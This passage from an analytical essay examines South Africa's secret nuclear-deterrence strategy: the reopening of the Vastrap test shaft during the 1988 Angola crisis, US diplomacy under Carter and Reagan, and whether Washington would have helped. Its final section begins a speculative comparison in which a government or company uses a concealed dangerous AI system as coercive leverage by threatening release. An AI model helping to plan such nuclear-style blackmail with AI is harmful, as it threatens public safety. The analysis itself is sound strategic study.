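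Even so, people can follow a plan that others think foolish. Fourie complained of "haywire thinking" by politicians and soldiers, which implies that they were thinking about what the bombs could do. Steward's remark is about whether South Africa could have gained leverage over the West, not whether Botha believed it could. As Opperman remembered it, Botha did see a political use for the weapons.

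### How to tell a plan from an excuse

A strategy written after a weapon is built can still shape how a government prepares to use it. South Africa's mining research helps explain why the bombs existed, but it doesn't show what Botha would have done with them in 1985.

The most useful evidence would be the 1978 document, especially if it specified who would approach Washington and in what circumstances. Officials who expected to carry out the strategy would have had to settle those details, while a justification invented afterward would need only a plausible purpose. A record of someone preparing the message to the Americans would be nearly as good, because the laboratories did not need such a message for their own work.

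Without those papers, it helps to look for decisions in which the strategy conflicted with the builders' interests. The reactor dropped in the 1985 cuts may be one, since the strategy's three phases of disclosure did not require plutonium. But an official of the Atomic Energy Corporation told Albright that Botha made the cuts because he saw that costs could escalate.

Armscor studied boosted bombs, which are more powerful, but showed little interest in them. Its officials later asked why yield would matter if the purpose was to demonstrate a capability. If they had made that argument at the time, it would show that the strategy was shaping the weapons. But Armscor also had a practical reason to reject boosted designs, because it had no equipment for handling tritium.

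The test shafts are the most revealing evidence, because Phase 3 depended on them and they had little other use. Yet South Africa left them unchecked for about a decade while it built the bombs. When the government reaffirmed the strategy in the mid-1980s, it asked how long an underground test would take, and Armscor could not answer until it had checked a shaft. A government relying on the plan would have learned the answer years earlier. The neglect suggests that the strategy was little more than an idea until Buys's group worked on it. The government's question suggests that it then began to treat the plan as something it might have to carry out.

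## Angola, 1987–88: the nearest the plan came to a test

In the first half of 1988 a large Cuban force advanced towards Namibia. This was close to the emergency that South Africa's planners had in mind. Later that year Armscor put a shed over one of the test shafts at Vastrap and opened the shaft for the first time since 1977. South Africa did not test a bomb, and the war ended that December in a negotiated settlement. The government never came closer to carrying out its plan, so the crisis gives some idea of whether it would have done so.

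### From Cuito Cuanavale to the border

In 1987 the Angolan army, on the advice of Soviet officers, set out for Jamba, UNITA's headquarters in the remote south-east. South African forces stopped it in October, and the Angolans fell back on Cuito Cuanavale, a small town with an air base. According to Brittain's *Cuba and Southern Africa*, Cuba's Central Committee decided on 16 November to send more troops to Angola. Pabian puts the reinforcements at 15,000.

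From December to March the South Africans attacked Cuito Cuanavale without taking it. In March the Cuban armed forces claimed that more than 20,000 heavy shells had landed in the area (statement held by the Wilson Center, 1988). Campbell, in *Military Defeat of the South Africans in Angola*, counts the battle as a South African defeat, though he sides with South Africa's opponents. South Africa had already broken the offensive it came to stop, but it then spent months failing to capture a small town more than 300 miles from its bases.

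The danger to Namibia came from further west, where Cuban and Angolan troops began advancing in March 1988. Pabian quotes Chester Crocker, the American official who mediated the peace talks, as writing that by late May the Cubans had a 250-mile front held by 12,000 of their best soldiers, with about 200 tanks and five types of anti-aircraft missile.

Fidel Castro described the same advance in *The Battle of the Truth and Martin Blandino's Book*, an essay published by Monthly Review in October 2008. He writes that 40,000 Cubans and 30,000 Angolans took part, but he probably counted men well behind the front, since Cuba had only about 50,000 troops in all of Angola. His engineers built a forward airstrip in weeks, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to send 12 more MiG-23 fighters. Castro says that with a few extra fuel tanks, his aircraft could have struck as far as Windhoek, the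 Namibian capital.

South Africa moved heavier units into northern Namibia and, in early June, called up its reserve of 140,000 men. Pabian writes that no serious confrontation followed. Castro says the South Africans negotiated only after taking the first blows, while still on Angolan soil.

The two sides agreed on a cease-fire on 5 August, and South Africa withdrew its troops from Angola by 1 September. Five Cuban tank brigades stayed within 200 kilometres of the Namibian border. On 15 November the negotiators in Geneva agreed that the Cubans would move north and then leave Angola in stages. The final agreement, which also provided for Namibia's independence, followed on 22 December.

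### No known message to Washington

This looks like the kind of situation Phase 2 was meant for. In his description of that phase, which Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, Stumpf gives the example of a Warsaw Pact threat to South African territory through "the surrogate Cuban forces in Angola". Pabian quotes another passage in which Stumpf counts Namibia as part of that territory.

South African diplomats had recommended private disclosure only if the conventional balance turned against their country, which may have been starting to happen. CIA analysts wrote the following year that the Cuban deployment had exposed South Africa's shortage of high-technology weapons. They thought it had made Pretoria more worried about defending itself against a larger, modern army.

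Yet no Phase 2 message from 1988 has come to light. Tielman de Waal, Armscor's managing director, later told foreign reporters that South Africa never "intentionally" went beyond Phase 1. Perhaps the government was waiting for the Cubans to cross into Namibia, which they never did. It also needed the message less than its planners had expected. The message was meant to make the Americans step in, and in 1988 American diplomats were already mediating and pressing for the Cubans to leave Angola, as South Africa wanted. A nuclear threat might have turned the Americans against South Africa. De Waal apparently believed that most Western governments already knew about the arsenal, in which case a private disclosure would have told them little.

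Eight days after the cease-fire, Pik Botha said publicly in Vienna that South Africa could make a nuclear weapon. This was the nearest thing to a disclosure, though he did not say that the country had any bombs. Pabian thinks Botha was guarding against a Cuban attack during the truce. But Botha had come to Vienna to discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he may have been trying to get better terms for signing it.

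### When Armscor returned to Vastrap

Armscor laid a concrete floor around the mouth of one shaft and built a corrugated iron hangar on top. Under this cover, workers pumped water out of the shaft and inspected it.

Armscor revealed the work in March 1993, a few days after de Klerk's speech, and dated it to 1987. *Pretoria came close to dropping nuclear bomb on Luanda* (Carlin, 1993) connected it with the heavy fighting in Angola at the end of that year. Other sources date it to 1988.

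| Source | Date given for the work |
|---|---|
| Armscor's statement of March 1993, reported by Carlin | 1987 |
| Stumpf's published articles | 1987 |
| The summary of Stumpf's workshop talk, April 1993 | 1988, with no month |
| Barletta and Ellington | June to October 1988 for the floor and hangar |
| Pabian | September and October 1988 for the shed, and the second half of October for the inspection |

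The later date is better supported. Stumpf contradicts himself, and the 1987 date otherwise depends on the early official statements. In 1995, Pabian checked the date with an official of the South African council that controls weapons exports. But Pabian cites the same book by Mitchell Reiss as Barletta and Ellington do, so their agreement on the year is not independent.

Their disagreement about the month matters because it bears on Armscor's motive. In June there was no cease-fire, and South Africa was calling up its reserves. If Armscor began work then, it was probably responding to the Cuban advance. By September South African troops had left Angola, so a shed begun that month looks more like a precaution in case the truce failed. Armscor could have started groundwork in June and put up the shed in September, but that is a guess. Pabian's dates are more precise and fit the timing of the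 truce.

### Readiness, preparation or signal

Barletta and Ellington give the most ordinary explanation, that Armscor was making sure it could carry out a Phase 3 test if the government ever wanted one. On this reading, the inspection was overdue maintenance prompted by the 1985 review and had little to do with the Cuban advance. But Armscor took about three years after the review to carry out the inspection, and did so during the largest Cuban deployment of the war, so it is hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

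Pabian's account is more convincing. He reports that the South Africans admitted reopening the shaft so that, if the cease-fire broke down, they could carry out a test in the hope of making Western governments intervene. He calls this an "insurance policy". His account fits the weeks between August and November, when South Africa had given up its positions in Angola and feared a surprise attack across the Namibian border. The cease-fire document described this as a period of "particular sensitivity" because the parties had not yet agreed on rules for military activity.

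So the work was probably preparation for a real test, to be carried out if the peace process failed, but it was only part of what a test would have needed. Neither Pabian nor Barletta and Ellington report that anyone took a bomb to the Kalahari or gave an order to explode one.

Renfrew Christie, a South African academic sentenced in 1980 to ten years in prison for passing nuclear secrets to the ANC, went further. In March 1993 he told Carlin that reopening the site was a clear sign that the government was "getting ready to use the thing", and he suggested that the government might have bombed Luanda. But a shaft in the Kalahari would not have helped to bomb a city, and Christie was relying on the 1987 date.

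A few months later Christie argued that the work could have been taken as a threat to test, and that this threat had got the Cubans to leave Angola. If so, the shed was a signal, and South Africa had used its bomb as leverage without announcing that it had one.

The obvious objection is that Armscor tried to hide the work. The company said the shed was meant to "minimize the risk of detection", and workers hauled away the water they had pumped out. Reporters who visited in 1993 found fibreglass tanks and army vehicles scattered over the site, presumably to make it look like an ordinary training ground from the air.

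However, the South Africans knew that satellites had found Vastrap in 1977, and they can hardly have been sure that nobody would notice a new building on top of a known test shaft. A half-hidden signal would also have let the United States deal with the matter quietly in 1988, whereas in 1977 it had to respond in public because the Soviet Union had publicised the site. The signal theory is therefore possible, but almost any pattern of concealment would fit it, so it needs evidence that someone received the signal.

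### What Washington and Moscow noticed

The National Security Archive lists Vastrap among the targets of American intelligence in South Africa. The trade journal Nuclear Fuel reported in 1993 that the CIA had kept the site on a short list for routine observation. The journal's source said that when the agency learned of the new activity, "Washington went ballistic".

That is the strongest evidence that the Americans saw the work, but it is fairly weak. The quoted remark does not show what anyone in Washington did next. The journal also places the discovery ten years after 1977, which is either a rough figure or a repeat of Armscor's mistaken date. Pabian, who analysed the programme for the US Department of Energy, made clear that he was assuming the United States had detected the work and understood it. He may not have been free to say more.

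The evidence about Moscow is even weaker. Unlike in 1977, nobody raised a public alarm. Some South African officials believed that Western or Soviet intelligence had spotted the work and that this affected the settlement, but they may have been guessing.

Christie asked whether the Americans had told P. W. Botha not to test, or had told Moscow that the Cubans must back off to prevent a nuclear war. Pabian thought some of these questions were still worth asking. Castro, whose government took part in the talks, discusses the negotiations and South Africa's bombs in his Monthly Review essay but does not mention Vastrap or any such American warning. The records of the American and Soviet negotiators would be the best place to look for an answer.

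Pabian rejects Christie's conclusion because the shed went up after the cease-fire. The shed therefore could not have caused the cease-fire, but the Cubans did not agree on a schedule for leaving until 15 November, a few weeks after the inspection. If Washington saw the shed and was alarmed, it could still have pushed harder in the last round of talks, though nobody has shown that it did.

### What the Cubans feared

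There is better evidence that the bombs affected Cuban soldiers. *Apartheid and Aggression* quotes Castro as writing that his troops advanced at night, "in groups of no more than 1,000 men", and kept a set distance apart in case the enemy used nuclear weapons. In his 2008 essay he adds that the Cubans had guessed from "certain information" that South Africa might have the bomb. They placed explosives in a dam in Angola, almost on the Namibian border and near the main South African positions. Castro does not say exactly how he meant to use the explosives, but they would have given an army without nuclear weapons a way to hit back.

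Spreading out makes sense against a small arsenal. If the 12,000 men at the front had moved in two columns, two bombs might have crippled the whole force. With the men split into twelve groups, five bombs that each destroyed one group would have left seven untouched. But scattered troops who move only at night are slower and harder to concentrate for an attack.

The other Cuban witness is Jorge Risquet, who handled African affairs for Castro. His evidence comes second-hand from Victor Zazeraj, the South African ambassador, who told Bell about a meeting with him in 2010. According to Zazeraj, Risquet confirmed that the Cubans were convinced South Africa had nuclear warheads for its G5 and G6 artillery, and that they therefore split up their troops and "never came anywhere near the Namibian border".

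South Africa had no nuclear artillery shells. If Risquet was right about what the Cubans believed, they were taking precautions against a weapon that did not exist, which was the aim of the strategy of uncertainty. But his claim about the border cannot be true of 1988, when the Cubans were marching towards it. He may have been thinking of earlier years, when they held a line much further north. Even then, the threat of South African air attack gave them another good reason to keep their distance, since Castro's account suggests that his pilots won control of the air only during the 1988 advance.

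Both accounts have problems as evidence. Zazeraj served the government that owned the bombs and told Bell that, in some ways, they had worked. Castro wrote long after de Klerk's speech, and an advance against a nuclear-armed enemy makes a more heroic story. He also wrongly claims that the Reagan administration supplied South Africa with seven nuclear weapons. Still, the marching orders and the mined dam are specific precautions, so the Cubans probably took the danger seriously.

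Bell concludes in *Apartheid and Aggression* that the nuclear threat made the Cubans less willing to take some escalatory steps. This is a plausible explanation of how they moved, but a much less plausible one of their larger decisions, because they escalated significantly while believing that South Africa might have the bomb. Fear of the bomb may have helped keep them out of Namibia, but Pabian thinks Cuba wanted to push South Africa into negotiations, which did not require crossing the border.

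The Cubans' precautions are evidence of direct deterrence, though of a fairly weak kind. They are not evidence of catalysis, because they did not depend on anything the Americans did. A supporter of the catalytic view could correctly reply that Phase 1 was always meant to make enemies cautious and that the appeal to Washington came later. But in that case, the Cuban evidence cannot show whether the appeal would have worked.

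### Why the two sides settled

South Africa had strong reasons to stop fighting that were unrelated to its nuclear weapons. The government drew on a small part of the population for its defence, and white deaths were politically costly. Cuban officials evidently knew this, since they warned publicly that "many white South Africans will die in battle". The army now faced modern air defences and had lost its advantage in the air. Military spending kept rising while sanctions and unrest were damaging the economy.

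South Africa had long refused to leave Namibia unless the Cubans left Angola, a condition known as linkage. The December 1988 settlement also secured that withdrawal, but South Africa had to accept an election in Namibia that its negotiators expected SWAPO to win. Castro could end an expensive thirteen-year commitment and claim a victory.

Soviet policy made this easier. South Africa's worst fear had been that the Soviet Union would keep sending reinforcements, but by the late 1980s Moscow was giving up its wider ambitions abroad. Yet Gorbachev also supplied fighters for the Cuban advance, so Soviet retrenchment explains the willingness to settle better than it explains the earlier fighting. American diplomats then had to reconcile these separate interests in a timetable that South Africa, Angola and Cuba would all accept.

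The Cuban advance, the cost of the war and the American mediation were already influencing events before the August cease-fire, while the best dating puts the shed at Vastrap later. The bombs may have made the Cubans more careful on their way south. If the Americans saw the work at Vastrap, it would have given them what Pabian calls "one more reason" to make sure the truce held. The settlement can be explained without either effect. The plan would have faced a much harder test if the truce had collapsed in late October, with the shaft open and five Cuban tank brigades within reach of Namibia.

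## Would Western governments have helped?

The three-phase plan could work only if Western governments would rather help South Africa than watch it test a bomb. P. W. Botha thought they would. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of how other governments tried to coerce South Africa, quotes him as saying, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running." When he approved the plan in 1978, he already had some evidence, because Western governments had believed in August 1977 that a South African test was close.

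### The test-site crisis of August 1977

On 6 August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that South Africa had almost finished a nuclear test site in the Kalahari. He asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. The Americans seem to have had similar satellite pictures but told Britain only after Brezhnev's letter, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

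Two days after writing to Carter, Moscow published the accusation. It soon added that NATO countries and Israel were helping South Africa. Andrew Young, Carter's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that South Africa's refusal to accept inspections "leaves us holding the bag". Washington therefore wanted both to prevent a test and to avoid blame for one.

The request to France in the table below comes from a State Department cable (1977), and the American terms of 19 August come from the department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977).

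| Date | From and to | Demand, threat or assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | United States to France | Act together, since the two countries were South Africa's major nuclear suppliers |
| 18 August | American ambassador to Pik Botha | A test, or any other step towards a nuclear explosive, would have "the most serious consequences for all aspects of our relations"; the UN Security Council might take up the matter at short notice |
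| August | France to South Africa | France might cut off fuel for the Koeberg power station |
| 19 August | United States to South Africa | Affirm that South Africa has no nuclear explosives and will not develop any, that the Kalahari site is not for testing them, and that there will be no tests in South Africa |
| 19 August | United States to South Africa | In return, Washington will take South Africa's word for now, and will be better able to hold off international action |
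| By 23 August | South Africa to United States | South Africa does not intend to develop nuclear explosives, the site is not for testing them, and there will be no tests; it is also willing to discuss joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Pik Botha had at first denied everything and asked for proof. *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (Vance, 1977) set out the American evidence. Botha later remembered the ambassador laying ten or twelve photographs on his desk. Washington had wanted its own technicians to inspect the site by 21 August, but it dropped this demand for fear that South Africa would harden its position.

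Carter's notes on his staff's memos show that his priority was preventing a nuclear test. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recommended finding out as much as possible about what the South Africans were doing. Carter wrote beside this, "no—Assure no test". Elsewhere he wrote that the Americans should let the South Africans "save face" if they had to lie about their plans.

These notes are good evidence for part of Botha's bet. The president plainly disliked the idea of a test, since he would accept a lie to prevent one. But he got what he wanted while offering almost nothing in return. The Americans promised no help against the Cubans, no fuel and no veto at the United Nations. They said only that South Africa's answers would affect their ability to "forestall or moderate" demands for action against it. On 4 November the Security Council imposed the mandatory arms embargo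 with American support, and the resolution also barred states from helping South Africa to make nuclear weapons.

South Africa did not keep its pledges either and went on building the bomb. Within about a week of the pledges, its finance minister, Owen Horwood, said the country reserved the right to use its nuclear potential for non-peaceful purposes. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. faces red after nuclear warning* reports that Pik Botha immediately repeated the assurances and Horwood then explained his remark as a protest against outside interference.

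The events of 1977 were arguably not a test of the plan, since no hostile army was approaching, South Africa had asked for nothing, and foreign satellites had found the test site before South Africa could choose when to reveal it. Still, every government that reacted put pressure on South Africa, and none treated the site as a sign that the country needed protection. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together. The Soviets used the fear of a test to get the Americans to restrain South Africa, whereas the planners hoped this fear would lead the Americans to restrain the Soviets.

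### Carter's terms

Carter's officials had ruled out military help before the crisis began. In January 1977 Brzezinski told Pik Botha, then South Africa's ambassador in Washington, that the United States would never intervene "on the side of a white minority government, even if communists were involved". South Africa later designed its nuclear strategy for that kind of emergency.

In May, Vorster met Carter's vice-president, Walter Mondale, in Vienna. According to the New Zealand newspaper Press (1977), Vorster warned that a growing communist presence threatened Africa's stability, and Mondale replied that racial segregation in South Africa was itself a cause of tension. Time's *Mondale v. Vorster* quotes Mondale telling reporters that the two governments were in "fundamental and profound disagreement". Mondale's view was a serious problem for any appeal to Washington, because if apartheid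 was causing the danger, helping the apartheid government would have made the danger worse.

Pabian writes that Carter and many of his closest advisers saw African nationalism, more than communist aggression, as the main force in the region, and thought it largely compatible with American interests. They needed South Africa's cooperation over Rhodesia and Namibia, but the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XVI* says the administration would not ignore the plight of black South Africans to get it.

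Carter used the supply of reactor fuel to press South Africa on nuclear matters. In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which stopped nuclear exports, even under existing contracts, to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspection. In June American officials told South Africa that they would supply the Koeberg fuel it had contracted for in 1974 only if it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at all its nuclear plants.

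Even so, the administration did not want to break off relations completely. Young, a fierce critic of apartheid, argued that the Americans had to stay close to the South Africans because they could not trust them. State Department officials understood that their offers of renewed cooperation were failing because Pretoria, as they wrote, "considers us unreliable on fuel supply" and on the American commitment to veto UN sanctions.

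Western governments already gave South Africa some protection. In 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a motion to expel it from the United Nations. In 1979 the United States voted against excluding it from the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual conference. But these favours required little of Western governments, which did them without a nuclear threat.

After the double flash over the South Atlantic in September 1979, Carter's officials drew up *Issues and Options Regarding USG Reaction to a Nuclear Test*, which considered whether to react at all if South Africa had tested a bomb, and whether to do so in public or in private. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in South Africa*, apparently from the following weeks, told the ambassador to see the prime minister alone as soon as possible. The suspected test did bring a quick,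 private approach at the highest level, but Vance presented it as a step towards deciding how to continue the nuclear talks and how to handle expected moves at the United Nations. He did not mention protecting South Africa.

### Reagan and Pik Botha's promise

Ronald Reagan was far more sympathetic. Under his policy of constructive engagement, American officials criticised South Africa less in public and tried to persuade its leaders to reform. He also wanted to reduce Soviet influence in the region, partly because his administration thought the Soviets wanted southern Africa's minerals and the tanker route around the Cape.

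On 15 May 1981 Reagan met Pik Botha at the White House. The notes of the meeting, quoted in *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, record that the president was no advocate of "one man, one vote once". Botha said South Africa would not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because joining would end speculation that it had the bomb, which was a deterrent "of major psychological value". Reagan was "particularly struck" by the argument, which he had not considered.

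Botha then promised that South Africa would "not execute an explosive test without first consulting the American Government". In return, he wanted fuel for Koeberg. According to Pabian, when Botha described the promise publicly in the 1990s, he said he had agreed to inform the United States beforehand. Consulting is a stronger commitment than informing because it gives the other side a chance to object or offer something.

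This was the nearest South Africa came to the bargain it imagined for Phase 2. A minister talked privately to a friendly president about a possible test, promised consultation before any test took place, and got something his country needed. He also came close to disclosing the bomb, since a government that could not test a nuclear weapon would have little reason to make such a promise. In a memorandum dated the day before, his ministry had told the Americans that the country's nuclear programmes were peaceful.

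But South Africa gained less than this suggests. Pabian writes that the Americans supplied no fuel. They let France manufacture it from uranium enriched outside the United States, and he doubts they could have done much to stop the sale. South Africa later sold its uranium stranded in America at an official loss of 57 million rand. Reagan wanted better relations anyway, so it is hard to know whether the promise changed his mind.

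Reagan helped only up to a point. His administration kept the arms embargo, the 1967 ban on American naval visits to South African ports, and the refusal to ship enriched uranium without full inspections. In 1982 it classified Armscor's subsidiaries as military bodies, which restricted what Americans could sell them. Since Reagan would not let American warships dock in Cape Town, he was unlikely to land troops there, although an emergency might have changed his view.

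### Congress

The anti-apartheid movement in the United States soon limited what Reagan could offer. Members of Congress began introducing sanctions bills in 1982. In July 1985 the Senate voted 80 to 12 for a bill that included a total ban on nuclear trade. To avoid a defeat, Reagan imposed narrower sanctions of his own that September.

They were not enough for Congress, which passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act in 1986 and overrode Reagan's veto. Reagan had protested that the act "ties the hands of the President". Its measures against apartheid included a ban on nuclear cooperation until South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The wider sanctions would end only when South Africa had released its political prisoners, lifted the state of emergency, legalised opposition parties, repealed two of the main apartheid laws and begun negotiations on democratic government.

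In the same year, Pik Botha told an American envoy, Richard Kennedy, that South Africa might join the treaty with reservations. Kennedy rejected conditional membership. He also warned that, because of pressure from Congress, relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform in South Africa.

These votes matter for Phase 2 because South Africa planned to send its message to the president. By 1987 Reagan could no longer promise South Africa trade or nuclear fuel, whatever he thought of its government. He could still talk to Moscow, because that required no law. In 1975 the Senate had cut off money for the war in Angola, and a decade later a much larger majority was ready to punish South Africa itself. Botha's planners had reason to think that Reagan would listen, but he controlled less of American policy each year.

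### What a private disclosure would have told Washington

American analysts had long suspected that South Africa was building nuclear weapons. According to an archive's summary, the Director of Central Intelligence's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structure*, an interagency memorandum from July 1978, predicted that South Africa would pursue a "covert program" even if it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In January 1980, analysts at the CIA and the State Department wrote that South Africa had probably built a test device by 1977, complete except for its uranium, and had since made enough uranium for one or several bombs.

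They were almost exactly right, but they lacked proof. In a 1978 assessment, the CIA admitted that it was "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to". American intelligence apparently never learned of the Armscor plant where the bombs were stored in vaults. History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators* describes the overall record as a failure to penetrate the programme's secrecy.

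Pabian takes a kinder view. He thinks that after 1977 few people doubted South Africa's intentions or its ability to build a bomb, and that the open question was how far it had gone. By the early 1980s, he writes, American officials had accepted that South Africa was in practice a nuclear power. A State Department official said in 1983 that it was "too late" to stop the programme by denying it technology, and was more worried that South Africa might sell nuclear materials.

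The two descriptions are compatible. Washington knew roughly what South Africa could do, but did not know how many bombs it had, where it kept them, or whether an aircraft could carry them. A private disclosure would have supplied those details, but they would not have surprised anyone very much, so the message's force would have come from the threat to test.

Suppose, for illustration, that a president thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that South Africa has a usable bomb, and a 25 per cent chance that it would test one if it had it. He then puts the chance of a test at 20 per cent. If South Africa proves only that it has the bomb, his estimate rises to 25 per cent. If he instead remains 80 per cent sure that it has the bomb but becomes 60 per cent sure that it would test one, his estimate rises to 48 per cent. Proof of the bomb therefore matters much less than proof of resolve, at least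 to someone who already suspects that South Africa has the bomb.

Disclosure would also have taken away the US president's ability to say he did not know. *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that the United States had never publicly stated that South Africa could make nuclear weapons, though its analysts took the programme for granted. While there was still doubt, a president could work with South Africa without defending its bomb. Once South Africa told him, he would have had to act on the information or hide it from Congress, and if he hid it, a leak could badly embarrass him.

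*Apartheid and Aggression* quotes a 1984 CIA judgement that a threat to test a nuclear weapon would put Washington "in an awkward position". This supports the planners' belief that such a threat would be hard to ignore, but it does not show how Washington would have responded. It could have punished South Africa instead of helping.

### Whether either side would have trusted the bargain

Pressure on South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for fourteen years. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* explains this with what it calls the assurance dilemma. A government that makes threats must also convince its target that the punishment will stop if the target gives in, because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Larger threats can make this worse, because a government that imposes penalties for several offences finds it harder to promise relief for correcting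 one of them.

South Africa was under pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid, and its leaders came to believe that joining the treaty would not relieve the pressure while they kept apartheid. Buys, the Armscor strategist, said "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty" when he recalled the choice after the 1977 crisis between ending the programme and building the weapons.

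The study rates the pressure on South Africa in four periods:

| Period | What South Africa did | Threats it faced | Its trust that relief would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Called off its test but kept the programme | Believable but still mild | Moderate |
| 1985 | Refused to join the treaty | Believable and painful | Weak |
| 1986–88 | Refused again | Believable and painful | Weak |
| 1989–93 | Gave up the bombs and joined the treaty | Believable and painful | Strong |

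South Africa conceded more when it had more reason to expect relief, and harsher threats did not make it give way. But the study covers only four periods and attributes the last concession mainly to the end of apartheid. The evidence from the other three depends on one scholar's judgment of both the pressure and the trust.

The records from the time are more persuasive than the ratings. In August 1977 the South African embassy in Washington told its government that American policy had "developed a momentum of its own", which would be hard to stop even if Carter changed his mind. This report is credible because diplomats writing home in secret had no need to make excuses. In 1980 CIA and State Department analysts reached a similar conclusion, writing that South Africa feared the Americans might promise to resume nuclear help and then revise or suspend it on their own.

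There is also evidence against this explanation. In the early 1980s the committee that guided the weapons programme decided to drag out talks on inspections for as long as possible and, if feasible, derail them at a late stage. Inspectors would have discovered how much technology South Africa had bought abroad, and a government stalling to hide this might have kept stalling whatever Washington promised. In February 1987 the government wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency that sanctions made it impossible to join the treaty, but this was a convenient claim for a government that still wanted its bombs.

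Distrust was probably an obstacle, though perhaps not the decisive one. *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics* (Ndzana Ndzana, 2024) lists credible rewards as one of four conditions for this kind of pressure to succeed. The others are understanding the target, making clear and acceptable demands, and caring more about the result than the target does. The Americans had trouble meeting at least the last condition, because they wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while South Africa's leaders thought they were fighting for survival.

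In Phase 2, South Africa would instead have been the one making the threat, and would have had to convince the Americans that helping would prevent a test. It would also have had to trust them to keep helping, which its leaders had good reason not to do after Operation Savannah, the cancelled fuel contracts and the votes in Congress.

But their distrust would have done less harm to a deal to postpone a test than it did to talks about the treaty. If the Americans had broken their word after South Africa joined the treaty, it would already have opened its plants and given up its bombs. South Africa could still carry out a postponed test if the Americans stopped helping, so it could accept a weaker promise.

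This made the bargain worse for the Americans, because the threat would remain. The message would also have revealed that South Africa had broken its 1977 pledges that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. The president would then have had to accept a new promise from the same foreign minister.

The Koeberg arrangement suggests that small exchanges could work despite this. Each side could check whether the other was delivering, and neither lost much if the deal failed. This method would have been hard to use in the emergency the planners imagined. If Cuban tanks had crossed into Namibia, South Africa would have needed a great deal of help quickly, and the Americans would have had no time to check whether it kept its word.

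South African officials might also have hesitated to send the message. When de Klerk's government dismantled the bombs, it at first planned to admit making highly enriched uranium but not weapons. It feared that a full confession would bring more punishment, and officials pointed to the UN's treatment of Iraq. P. W. Botha's government would also have been admitting guilt to those best placed to punish it, though it would have been more desperate than de Klerk's and might have taken the risk.

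### The case for help

The most likely help was diplomacy with the Soviet Union. A US president could have warned Moscow that South Africa would soon test a bomb, or even use one, unless the Cubans stopped. He could have done this secretly, without troops or money from Congress, and described it to his officials as preventing a nuclear crisis.

Moscow had its own reasons to listen to Washington. Brezhnev had taken the prospect of a South African test seriously enough to write to Carter personally, and the superpowers had then worked together for two weeks. If the Soviet government still felt the same way in the 1980s, Washington would have been asking it to help prevent a test that neither government wanted.

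The analysts of January 1980 also thought that strategists in Pretoria might expect a demonstration of the bomb to make the West less willing to undermine South Africa. In this view, Western governments would fear that a desperate regime might start a nuclear confrontation, or that an unstable successor might inherit its weapons. A president might then help a government he disliked because he feared what would happen to its bombs if it fell.

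South Africa also won modest concessions by bargaining over its nuclear policy. In September 1987 it was close to suspension from the International Atomic Energy Agency when P. W. Botha announced that he was ready to negotiate over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The next day the American and Soviet delegations both cited his statement as a reason to keep South Africa in, and the agency put off its decision, although he had offered only talks.

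A secret appeal to Reagan before the sanctions votes of 1985 therefore had a reasonable chance of producing American pressure on the Soviet Union, but that pressure might not have worked. Cuba decided on its own to send reinforcements in 1987, so the Soviet Union may not have been able to stop it just by asking. The Soviet Union could also have made the American warning public, as it had the discovery of the test site, and left the United States to explain why it was speaking for South Africa.

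### The case for punishment

The 1980 memorandum also lists what the United States stood to lose if South Africa became an open nuclear power. According to the memorandum, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan might feel freer to build or reveal nuclear weapons if South Africa suffered no serious consequences. Neighbouring African states would look to Moscow for protection. The region would divide further between the two blocs, and American influence would shrink.

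An American rescue of South Africa would have encouraged the governments on that list. The analysts thought it "virtually certain" that demands for UN sanctions would intensify if South Africa became a nuclear weapons state. They thought the Security Council would very likely ban all foreign supplies to the country's nuclear programme, and might adopt broader economic sanctions.

That forecast concerned a publicly known arsenal, so it applies more directly to Phase 3 than to a secret message. An underground test would have made it very hard for a US president to oppose sanctions. After a private disclosure, the president could have waited, and he might have preferred to threaten South Africa first, as Carter had done in 1977. Carter's threat had stopped a planned test within days and had required almost nothing of the United States.

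By 1987 Washington had already imposed many of its penalties, so it had fewer left to threaten. European governments and banks could still have done serious damage. Foreign creditors had called in their loans in the mid-1980s, and South Africa had resorted to controls on money leaving the country.

A president could also have urged Moscow to restrain the Cubans while supporting new sanctions on South Africa, and he would have had no reason to make one a condition of the other. This seems more likely than either a rescue or sanctions alone. South Africa's leaders would have resented it, but if they really believed the alternative was a Soviet-backed army on the Orange River, they might still have thought the message worth sending.

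## Could a concealed AI capability work as the same lever?

A government or company that had secretly built a dangerous AI system could in principle copy South Africa's plan. It would privately tell a protector about the system, ask for help, and hint that it would release the system if the protector refused. No one appears to have published this comparison, so the test below is not based on specialist literature.

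The South African plan needed five things, and an AI version would need a counterpart for each.

| Requirement | In the South African plan | With a concealed AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| A patron | The United States | A stronger state or, for a company, its own government |
| A danger the client cannot meet alone | Soviet reinforcements behind a Cuban advance | An invasion, or theft and sabotage by a foreign state |
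| Private proof the patron can check | A bomb that Western officials could inspect | A demonstration, or a chance to test the system |
| A public step the patron wants to prevent | A nuclear test | Publishing the system, or attacking someone with it |
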